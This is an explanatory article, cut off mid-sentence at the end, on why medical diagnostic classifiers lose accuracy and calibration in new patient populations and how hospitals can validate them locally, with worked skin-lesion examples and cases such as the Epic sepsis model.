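# When a diagnostic model meets a new population: why accuracy falls, why the model does not say so, and how to find out

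## Diagnostic classifiers, training populations and the ways patients can differ

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes information about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole, a chest X-ray or a set of blood results, and returns a probability for each diagnosis it covers. Developers fit it to past cases with known diagnoses. The patients in those cases are the training population, and the patients on whom a hospital later uses the model are the target population. Target patients may be older, darker-skinned or less likely to be ill than the training patients, or may have been photographed with a different camera.

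Diagnostic models often do worse when they are moved to a new population. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner implemented the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which failed on outside data. Some twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic engine designed on one site's data could work at others, because surveys showed how much the frequency and presentation of disease varied from place to place.

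A loss of accuracy in a new population would do less harm if the model's output showed it, but usually it doesn't. Each predicted diagnosis comes with a confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to that diagnosis, and this can stay high when the diagnosis is wrong. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) calls this *silent failure*.

### An invented example: the skin-lesion classifier

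Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs from a referral clinic, which sees patients whose own doctors already suspect a problem. Of these photographs, 2,000 (20%) show melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells. Dark-skinned patients appear in 100 (1%), and 10 of those 100 show melanoma. A general clinic then adopts the model. Of every 1,000 patients there, 20 (2%) have melanoma and 400 (40%) have dark skin.

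The clinics are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) audited 1.1 million public skin images in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*. They estimate that the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, the scale dermatologists use, make up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of patients at dermatology visits worldwide. (A model inferred the skin type for nearly all the images because few were labelled with one.) The high share of melanoma is also realistic. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious, so biopsy-confirmed images do not represent pigmented lesions in general.

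### From labelled cases to a diagnosis

The model estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each diagnosis $y$ given the input $x$. It first computes a score for each diagnosis, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for melanoma and 0 for benign become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

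Training adjusts the parameters to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible on average. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the lesion above is a melanoma the loss is 0.13, and if it is benign the loss is 2.13. Over $N$ labelled cases the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

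where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. This is empirical risk minimisation, in the terms of *Investigating Group Distributionally Robust Optimization for Deep Imbalanced Learning* (2023).

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, note that minimising the average loss often leaves minority groups with poor performance. In the invented clinic, suppose the model has an average loss of 0.2 on lighter-skinned patients and 1.0 on dark-skinned patients, who make up 1% of the total. The overall average is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.208. Halving the loss on dark-skinned patients would lower this average by about 0.005, as would reducing the loss on everyone else from 0.2 to 0.195, so training to minimise the average does not favour the first improvement. At the general clinic, where 40% of patients are dark-skinned, the same model with the same two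 losses has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52, two and a half times as high.

A clinic turns a probability into a decision by setting a threshold and acting on every patient at or above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on the harm of each kind of mistake. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated correctly. When clinicians from several countries discussed the matter, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%.

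### Accuracy and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Both measures depend on the patients as well as the model. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a chest X-ray model whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

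AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data were not used to develop it.

Because AUROC depends only on the ranking of patients, it is blind to whether the probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, while even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration is the property that such a division destroys. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the disease. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the gap.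 Analysts sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, compare the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed}_b - \text{stated}_b\,\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.18 means that the stated probabilities miss by 18 percentage points on average.

### Four kinds of shift

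Statisticians treat each training case as a draw from a joint distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, which gives the frequency of every combination of input $x$ and diagnosis $y$. The target population has its own distribution, $p_{\text{target}}(x, y)$, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, $p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, and in some of the named shifts, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

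**Covariate shift** changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. A hospital might train a prostate cancer model on scans of mostly younger men and use it on older men, whose prostates differ in size and appearance. If a scan of a given appearance still implies the same chance of cancer, the shift is purely covariate, and a perfect estimate of $p(y \mid x)$ would still be correct for the older men. Real models estimate it well only for scans like those they learned from, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that there is no guarantee of performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data.

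**Prevalence shift** changes $p(y)$ and leaves $p(x \mid y)$ alone: the disease is more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. The differences can be enormous. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. (The patients' ages differed as well, so prevalence was not the only change.)

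When prevalence changes, the same image implies a different probability of disease. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for every input are multiplied by the same factor: the odds of disease in the target population divided by the odds in the training population. For the invented clinics, that factor is (2/98) ÷ (20/80), or about 0.08. Provided that melanomas and benign lesions each look the same in both places, a lesion with a 50% chance of being melanoma at the referral clinic has only a 7.5% chance at the general clinic, but the model still returns 50%.

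**Concept shift** is a change in $p(y \mid x)$ that no such common factor explains. It often happens because people define or record the diagnosis differently. Lasko and colleagues describe a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records vendor. Its measured performance dropped at a new site at least partly because the researchers there defined sepsis more carefully. The same patient could count as a case under one definition but not the other.

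**Acquisition shift** arises from differences in equipment. A model trained on images from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner will receive different images of the same anatomy from an ordinary 1.5-tesla machine. Some papers, including *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), class scanner differences as covariate shift. A separate name is useful because the remedy may be to adjust the images rather than the choice of patients.

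Real moves to a new population mix these forms. The general clinic combines a tenfold fall in prevalence with a very different set of patients, so neither definition fits it exactly. The forms are also hard to tell apart from a model's outputs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that a change in image characteristics can alter the spread of those outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

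### Absent, rare and wrongly labelled groups

A model can serve a group of patients badly for quite different reasons, and people often call all of them "bias". The simplest reason is that the training data includes no one from that group. If the referral clinic had photographed no dark-skinned patients, the average loss would have included no errors on them, and every answer about them would be extrapolated from lighter skin.

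The invented data include few images of dark skin, so the model has only 10 melanomas on dark skin to learn from, compared with 1,990 on lighter skin. Public datasets come close to this imbalance. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) describes one with 223 melanoma images for the two darkest skin types, only 8 of them for the lighter of the two, and 2,937 for the other four types. Small numbers can also mislead the model. Melanoma makes up 10% of the invented dark-skinned images and 20% of the rest, so the model may learn that dark skin halves the chance of melanoma, when the difference may only reflect which patients were referred.

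It is less clear in practice than the arithmetic suggests how much of the loss in accuracy comes from rarity. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021) tested leading skin models of the time on images that included many examples of dark skin and uncommon diseases. AUROC was 29–40 percent lower than in the models' original results, and both the dark skin and the uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six later studies and found a smaller gap, with an AUROC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI.

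In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) tested a model on cases from Stanford Health Care, which had supplied none of the model's training data, and found no association between skin type and correct answers. The mix of skin conditions mattered more. When they resampled the Stanford cases to match the training mix, accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points on clinicians' photographs and 8.4 on patients' own. Few studies can settle whether skin type affects accuracy because, as *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* notes, the literature on dermoscopy (magnified skin imaging) rarely reports accuracy separately by skin type.

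A group can also be well represented in the data but wrongly labelled. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this in eleven pairings of an image dataset with a patient attribute such as age or sex. They relabelled 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy, trained models on the altered labels and tested them on correct ones. The harm depended on how easily a classifier could tell from the image which group a patient belonged to. When the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant drop in performance, since the mislabelled group benefited from the rule the model had learned on everyone else. When the group was easy to recognise, as with sex on chest X-rays, the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

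The remedy depends on whether a group is rare in the training data or mislabelled. More images help if the group is rare, but not if it is mislabelled and the new images are labelled in the same way. If the test set has the same wrong labels, the model's errors will count as correct.

### Either failure can occur alone

The fall in prevalence at the general clinic by itself harms only calibration. Melanomas still score above benign lesions as often as before, so AUROC, sensitivity and specificity do not change, but the predicted risks are far too high. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows how overestimated risks can affect treatment by comparing two British heart-risk models. In 2 million patients, the models had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk.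 At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

Accuracy and calibration also vary independently in image classifiers. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, compared ways of adapting a model that links images and text to grade diabetic eye disease. One method was about 72% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 11.5%. Three others were roughly 68% to 75% accurate, with ECEs of 3.5% to 4.8%.

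The reverse is also possible. If the general clinic's camera were so poor that the model returned 2% for every patient, the model's AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing, yet its calibration would be perfect, because 2% of the patients do have melanoma. A clinician could at least see from the identical results that the model was not useful.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a neural network trained on one hospital system's chest X-rays and tested on another's. AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and from 0.932 to 0.855 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The losses are nearly equal, but ECE at the new hospital was 0.022 for pneumothorax and 0.181 for effusion. The pneumothorax loss is less certain than the effusion loss, because the home test set had only 202 images and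 the uncertainty ranges for pneumothorax at the two hospitals overlap.

Although the network's ECE for pneumothorax was low, its average confidence when it was wrong about pneumothorax was 0.83. These two results are compatible, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets about 17 in every 100 answers wrong at 83% confidence. But ECE is an average over all patients, so a clinician cannot use it to identify which confident answers are wrong.

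## Testing a model on the patients it will be used on

When a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere, it cannot tell from the model's output alone whether accuracy and calibration have changed, so it has to compare that output with the known diagnoses of its own patients. Most developers have already done an internal validation, testing the model on held-back cases from the training population. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a place or period not included in the training data. This is most useful to a hospital when the patients tested resemble those it will treat.

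### The training patients and the missing groups

The hospital should first read what the developer discloses about the training population: where and when the data came from, the patients' ages, sexes and ethnicities, how many had the disease, what equipment produced the images and who made the diagnoses. Developers often disclose little of this. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups. If the developer will not say whether a group was in the training data, the hospital should assume that it was not.

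Next, the hospital lists the groups in its target population that are missing or rare in the training data. At the invented general clinic, the first group is dark-skinned patients, who make up 40% of the clinic's patients but appear in 1% of the training images. The list also includes patients whose lesions no doctor has yet found suspicious, because the referral clinic saw hardly any of them.

Differences in equipment and procedure can also affect a model's accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues tested a model that detects an enlarged heart on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 48% in men and 46% in women, so an audit by sex alone would have shown only a small gap. But sensitivity was 59% when the X-ray beam passed through the patient from back to front, and 46% when it passed from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

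### Cases with a trustworthy diagnosis

The hospital then collects local cases, preferably consecutive patients from the clinic that will use the model. Each case needs a reference diagnosis that does not depend on the model. For skin lesions a biopsy is the obvious choice, but testing the model only on biopsied lesions would select patients like those at the referral clinic, so the general clinic also has to follow up the lesions that nobody biopsied.

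Labels that come with existing data can be wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example in which software that extracted labels from radiologists' reports recorded pneumonia for a patient whose report found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". Expert readers can also disagree about the correct label. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. A hospital that relies on readers therefore needs several for each case, and a rule for settling disagreements.

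The hospital also has to watch for the model influencing the diagnoses it is tested against. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Doctors were already receiving the model's alerts, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level, which suggests that the effect was small. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends running a new model in "silent mode" first. Staff compare its predictions for current patients with the eventual diagnoses, but the predictions play no part in care.

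### A threshold fixed in advance

The hospital writes down the threshold it will use before anyone looks at the results. If the testers instead pick the threshold that works best on the test cases, the model will look better than it is, because they have partly fitted it to those cases.

Keeping the threshold fixed during testing also reveals failures that adjusting it for the new data would hide. Rafferty and Rajan set each model's thresholds on data from the same source as its training data, then applied them unchanged to other datasets. One model, trained on the CheXpert dataset from Stanford, had an average sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.79 on CheXpert data. On MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, its sensitivity rose to 0.90 and its specificity fell to 0.32, so it would have falsely flagged about two-thirds of the patients without a given finding.

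If the original threshold fails, the hospital can choose another, but it should test the new threshold on cases it did not use to make the choice.

### How many cases a group needs

Suppose the skin-lesion model finds 27 of 30 melanomas. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 30 melanomas might have given a different figure. A 95% interval shows which true sensitivities are reasonably compatible with the result. If the model finds $k$ of $n$ cancers, the lower limit $p_L$ of the exact interval is the sensitivity at which a result of $k$ or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

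$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p_L^{\,j}\,(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

The upper limit is the sensitivity at which a result of $k$ or fewer would be equally rare. If the model detects 27 of 30 melanomas, the interval runs from about 73% to 98%, so the model may miss anywhere from one melanoma in fifty to more than one in four. If it detects 270 of 300, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval narrows to 86% to 93%.

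The number of cancers in the group is what matters, and it can be very small even when the group is large. Of every 1,000 patients at the general clinic, 400 have dark skin. If melanoma is as common in them as in the other patients, only 8 of the 400 have it.

| Melanomas in dark-skinned patients | Found by the model | 95% interval for sensitivity | Consecutive patients the clinic must test |
|---|---|---|---|
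| 8 | 7 | 47% to almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% | 3,750 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | 12,500 |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% | 37,500 |

Even if the model found all 8 melanomas, the lower limit would be only 63%. Melanoma is rarer on dark skin, so the clinic would need still more patients than the table shows. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. To trust the result for a particular group, a hospital should apply that rule within the group.

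Specificity is much easier to measure. The same 1,000 patients include 392 dark-skinned people without melanoma, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within about 3 percentage points.

A clinic can save time by estimating sensitivity from earlier melanomas on dark skin in its pathology archive. These cases should not go into the calibration test unless the analysts weight them back to their true frequency. Otherwise the disease will seem more common than it is, and the model's predicted risks will look too low.

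With few cases, a model can also appear to work badly for a group just by chance. If a hospital checks twenty groups that the model works equally well for, it should expect about one of the 95% intervals to miss the true value by chance. A poor result in a small group, or a good result with a wide interval, is a reason to collect more cases from that group.

### What to report

The report should give sensitivity, specificity and calibration, with intervals, for all patients together and for each group on the list. Leaving out calibration can hide a serious fault. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) took a diabetes model built on one US health survey, NHANES, and tested it on another, BRFSS. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted risks, all above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes.

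Testers can work out whether such errors matter by calculating net benefit, which weighs the patients a model finds against its false alarms. At a threshold $t$, with $N$ patients, $TP$ correct alarms and $FP$ false ones,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one cancer found. Suppose the skin model finds 18 of the 20 melanomas in 1,000 patients and raises 90 false alarms. The net benefit is 18 − 90/9 = 8 per 1,000 patients. Referring everyone would find all 20 melanomas but raise 980 false alarms, for a net benefit of about −89. The diabetes model had a positive net benefit at thresholds from 10% to about 18%. Above that it was negative, so a clinic would have done better to screen nobody than to follow the model.

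### What external validations have found

The best-known survey of external validations, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), is dated because it covers papers published from 2015 to early 2021. It compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms that read medical images, drawn from 83 studies. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 algorithms (81%). The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No study characteristic was associated with the size of the drop. The external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones. Yu and colleagues also warn of publication bias, so the true losses may have been larger.

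Some individual results from that period were far worse. *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* tested six models on three external datasets and obtained AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.65. Three of the six had been published, with reported AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95. The large drops that Daneshjou and colleagues found with the Diverse Dermatology Images also date from these years.

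Newer work has found both small and large losses. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. AUROC fell by 0.05 on average when a model was tested on images from a different manufacturer's scanner or a different scanning protocol.

Rafferty and Rajan ran a harsher test. They trained seven kinds of neural network on each of four public chest X-ray datasets, three American and one Spanish, and tested every model on all four. To make the comparison fair, they matched the labels for six categories, including pneumonia and "no finding", and used only X-rays taken from back to front. DenseNet161, trained on the Boston images, had an AUROC of 0.879 on that dataset and 0.501 on the Stanford images, which is no better than guessing. But the AUROC of ResNet101, trained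 on images from the US National Institutes of Health, fell only from 0.913 to 0.895 on the Spanish images.

Performance on the Stanford images was a poor guide to which models would fail on the Spanish images. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, both trained on the Stanford images, had nearly equal AUROCs there, 0.816 and 0.831. On the Spanish images, ResNet101 scored 0.880 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.543.

Swings this large call for some caution. Rafferty and Rajan trained each model once, from a single random starting point, so part of the difference between networks may be luck. The Spanish data also contained only 48 images of a collapsed lung, about five of which would have been in the test set. The published AUROC is a plain average over the six categories, so those five or so images determined a sixth of each Spanish score.

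*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a smaller, very recent study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. The model sorts pregnant women by risk, using measurements such as blood pressure and blood glucose, and the researchers tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. AUROC fell from 0.964 on the Asian benchmark data to 0.865, and expected calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.234. With specificity held at 80%, sensitivity dropped from 0.957 to 0.745. The results depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on one public source kept an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another fell to 0.816.

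In the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the model's AUROC was only 0.581 (95% interval 0.430 to 0.732), so it might be useless in this group or moderately good. It falsely flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Some drop in AUROC was likely anyway, because these women were chosen for having similar glucose readings. Van Calster and colleagues explain that AUROC tends to be lower when patients are more alike, because the model has less to tell them apart by.

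Other models may keep their accuracy in new populations, but the evidence is indirect. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis of algorithms that detect macular degeneration from photographs of the retina, found a pooled sensitivity of 0.91 in nine studies with external validation and 0.90 in five without. Sensitivity was also similar in high-income countries (0.91) and in low- and middle-income countries (0.90), but only three studies came from the poorer countries, and the interval around their estimate ran from 0.77 to 0.97. Both comparisons are between different algorithms in different studies, so they cannot show that any one algorithm kept its accuracy in a new population.

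### Two versions of the Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model has had more outside testing than most diagnostic models. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version, which hundreds of US hospitals were then using, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the developer's figure of 0.76 to 0.83, as reported by Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

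Part of the gap may have come from differing definitions of sepsis. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) notes that the Michigan researchers used criteria from public health agencies, while the developer based its definition on the treatment patients received. But the problem extended beyond Michigan. TechTarget reports that the Epic Sepsis Model had an average AUROC of 0.65 in a review of studies published up to August 2025.

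Epic released a second version in 2022. Unlike the first, it lets a hospital fine-tune the model, adjusting its parameters using data from the hospital's own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it before switching it on. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, run silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the new model did disproportionately badly.

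This is good evidence that a model can perform as its developer promised. But none of the four systems tried the model without local fine-tuning, so we can't conclude that it would do as well without it. The choice of sepsis definition probably helped too. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic built the second version to predict sepsis under a set of criteria called Sepsis-3, and Wong and colleagues judged it by the same criteria.

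A hospital deciding whether to use the model would still need the details. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. The first would have caught fewer cases with a threshold of 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before that point, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

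The result also depends on how predictions are counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. At Emory Healthcare, AUROC was 0.90 when each hospital encounter was counted once, and 0.76 when every score was counted separately and judged by whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay. The first figure measures how well the model identifies patients who will develop sepsis at some point, and the second measures how far a nurse can rely on the score at a given moment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many published validations count only by patient.

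### Finding groups that nobody listed

Testing by group requires someone to think of the group and record who belongs to it. Bissoto and colleagues tried to remove that limit with subgroup discovery, in which a computer sorts the test cases into groups by itself. They used the enlarged-heart model described above, which they had trained on part of a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays.

The method works in stages:

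1. A second neural network, which had no medical training, turns each test image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists.
2. The researchers combine these numbers with the predictions of the heart model.
3. A clustering algorithm gathers cases with similar numbers into groups.
4. The researchers measure sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in each group, using the known diagnoses.
5. They compare the members' records with everyone else's to find out what the group has in common, such as sex, the angle of the X-ray or a pacemaker.

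The search produced 15 groups of between 223 and 4,354 images. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across these groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across the groups defined in advance from patients' records. In one group, largely men with a high body mass index, the model found only about one enlarged heart in ten. It was still right 89% of the time because most of that group did not have the condition.

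The clustering method partly explains the widest gaps, though, because it uses the model's own predictions and can group together patients predicted to be ill. Sensitivity in such a group will be high and specificity low almost by definition. The group with the lowest accuracy, 0.61, fits this pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. A hospital would learn more from the group of heavier men, because a clinician can recognise its members before seeing the prediction.

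The results for other groups had no clear explanation. Two of them had similar profiles, both with many patients with tubes or other support devices, yet sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. The records did not include whatever explained the difference, even though this dataset lists more than 80 attributes.

A search through many patient groups will also find some on which the model appears to perform poorly only by chance. Before acting on a group found this way, a hospital should check the result on new cases, as it would check a new threshold. The search needs thousands of labelled cases, so a small clinic is unlikely to be able to do it alone.

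### One validation or one at every site

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a single external validation is "only a snapshot". One of their examples is a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted. Based on the spread of the results, the researchers calculated that the ratio at a new site could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that had read about only one of these tests could not have known whether the model would greatly overstate the risk to its own patients or understate it by nearly half.

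Hospital type affects a model's accuracy even within one specialty. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Van Calster and colleagues object to journals requiring external validation in every paper on a new model, because researchers can pick the one setting where the model did well.

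Youssef and colleagues go further and suggest that external validation may not be necessary. They propose "recurring local validation", in which each site tests the model on its own past records, runs it in silent mode, fine-tunes it if necessary and keeps testing it after launch. They argue that even a model that has worked in a very similar hospital needs this testing, because nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and hospitals with similar patients can still differ in equipment and routines. Fine-tuning strengthens their case, because hospitals that adjust the model to their own patients end up using slightly different models, and a test of one is only indirect evidence about the others.

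Hospitals have to do local testing themselves, and it takes the most work where the information is most needed. If the general clinic sees 5,000 patients a year, it will take two and a half years to collect 100 melanomas in dark-skinned patients, even assuming, generously, that melanoma is equally common in them. Specialists have to establish a reference diagnosis for all 12,500 patients. Meanwhile the clinic either goes without the model or uses it before knowing whether it works for that group. By the end the clinic may also have bought a new camera, and the results might not apply to its images. Silent testing can be impractical too. Wong and colleagues could not run both Epic models silently because the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care.

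A small site needs evidence from elsewhere as well as its own testing. A few hundred consecutive patients are enough to reveal a badly wrong threshold or a large calibration error, and every site can test that many. Estimating sensitivity in a small group of patients usually requires results from several sites. Sites can follow the approach used in the Epic study, where each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own patients and the researchers then compared the results without any patient data leaving the site.

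## Finding the cause when accuracy falls

If a local test shows that accuracy has fallen, the hospital needs to know the cause before it tries a remedy, because the wrong remedy can make the model worse. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* warns that correcting a model for a change in prevalence when the images themselves have changed can badly damage its calibration. Adjusting the images does not correct for a change in prevalence.

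Seven causes are common, and several can act at once. The table lists the usual sign of each and a check that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Cause | Usual sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Sensitivity and specificity hold, but predicted risks are too high or too low throughout | Multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the new population's odds of disease to the training population's, and see whether the risks now match |
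| Different definition or recording of the diagnosis | Many "errors" are borderline cases, or come from one department's records | Relabel a sample by the training data's rules and measure again |
| Acquisition shift | Accuracy differs between devices, or changes on the day a new one arrives | Compare devices on the same patients |
| Shortcut | Accuracy is very high at home and much lower elsewhere | Change the suspected feature and nothing else |
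| Disease that looks different | Sensitivity falls, and the missed cases share a stage, subtype or body site | Compare sensitivity within one stage or subtype |
| Too few training examples | The model does badly on the same group at home | Retrain with more of that group's cases |
| Underspecification | Models that are equally accurate at home disagree in the new population | Retrain several times from different random starting points and test every copy |

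A hospital can correct the odds, relabel cases and compare devices on its own. Retraining usually requires the developer's help, because few hospitals have the training data.

### The same model at a lower prevalence

A change in prevalence can make an unchanged model look broken. Suppose the skin-lesion model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% at both of the invented clinics. With prevalence $\pi$, the share of positive results that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is

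$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

| Per 1,000 patients | Referral clinic (20% melanoma) | General clinic (2% melanoma) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Negative results that are right | 97% | 99.8% |

At the general clinic, the model still misses one melanoma in ten and wrongly flags one benign lesion in ten, as it did before. But a doctor there sees more than five false alarms for every melanoma and may conclude that the model has failed.

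*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case in which the pneumonia rate was not the only difference between hospitals. The team trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images had a pneumonia label, and tested it on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonias in each place, a positive result was right 48% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.4% of the time at the NIH.

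The difference in prevalence explains most of that fall in PPV. Even if specificity had stayed at Mount Sinai's 43%, PPV at the NIH would have been only about 2% by the formula. But specificity fell to 18% and AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.717. A shift in prevalence alone can cause neither change, so something else had changed too.

A hospital can look for a prevalence shift even before it has any diagnoses. The method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* compares a batch of new images with a reference set that represents the patients on whom the developers validated the model:

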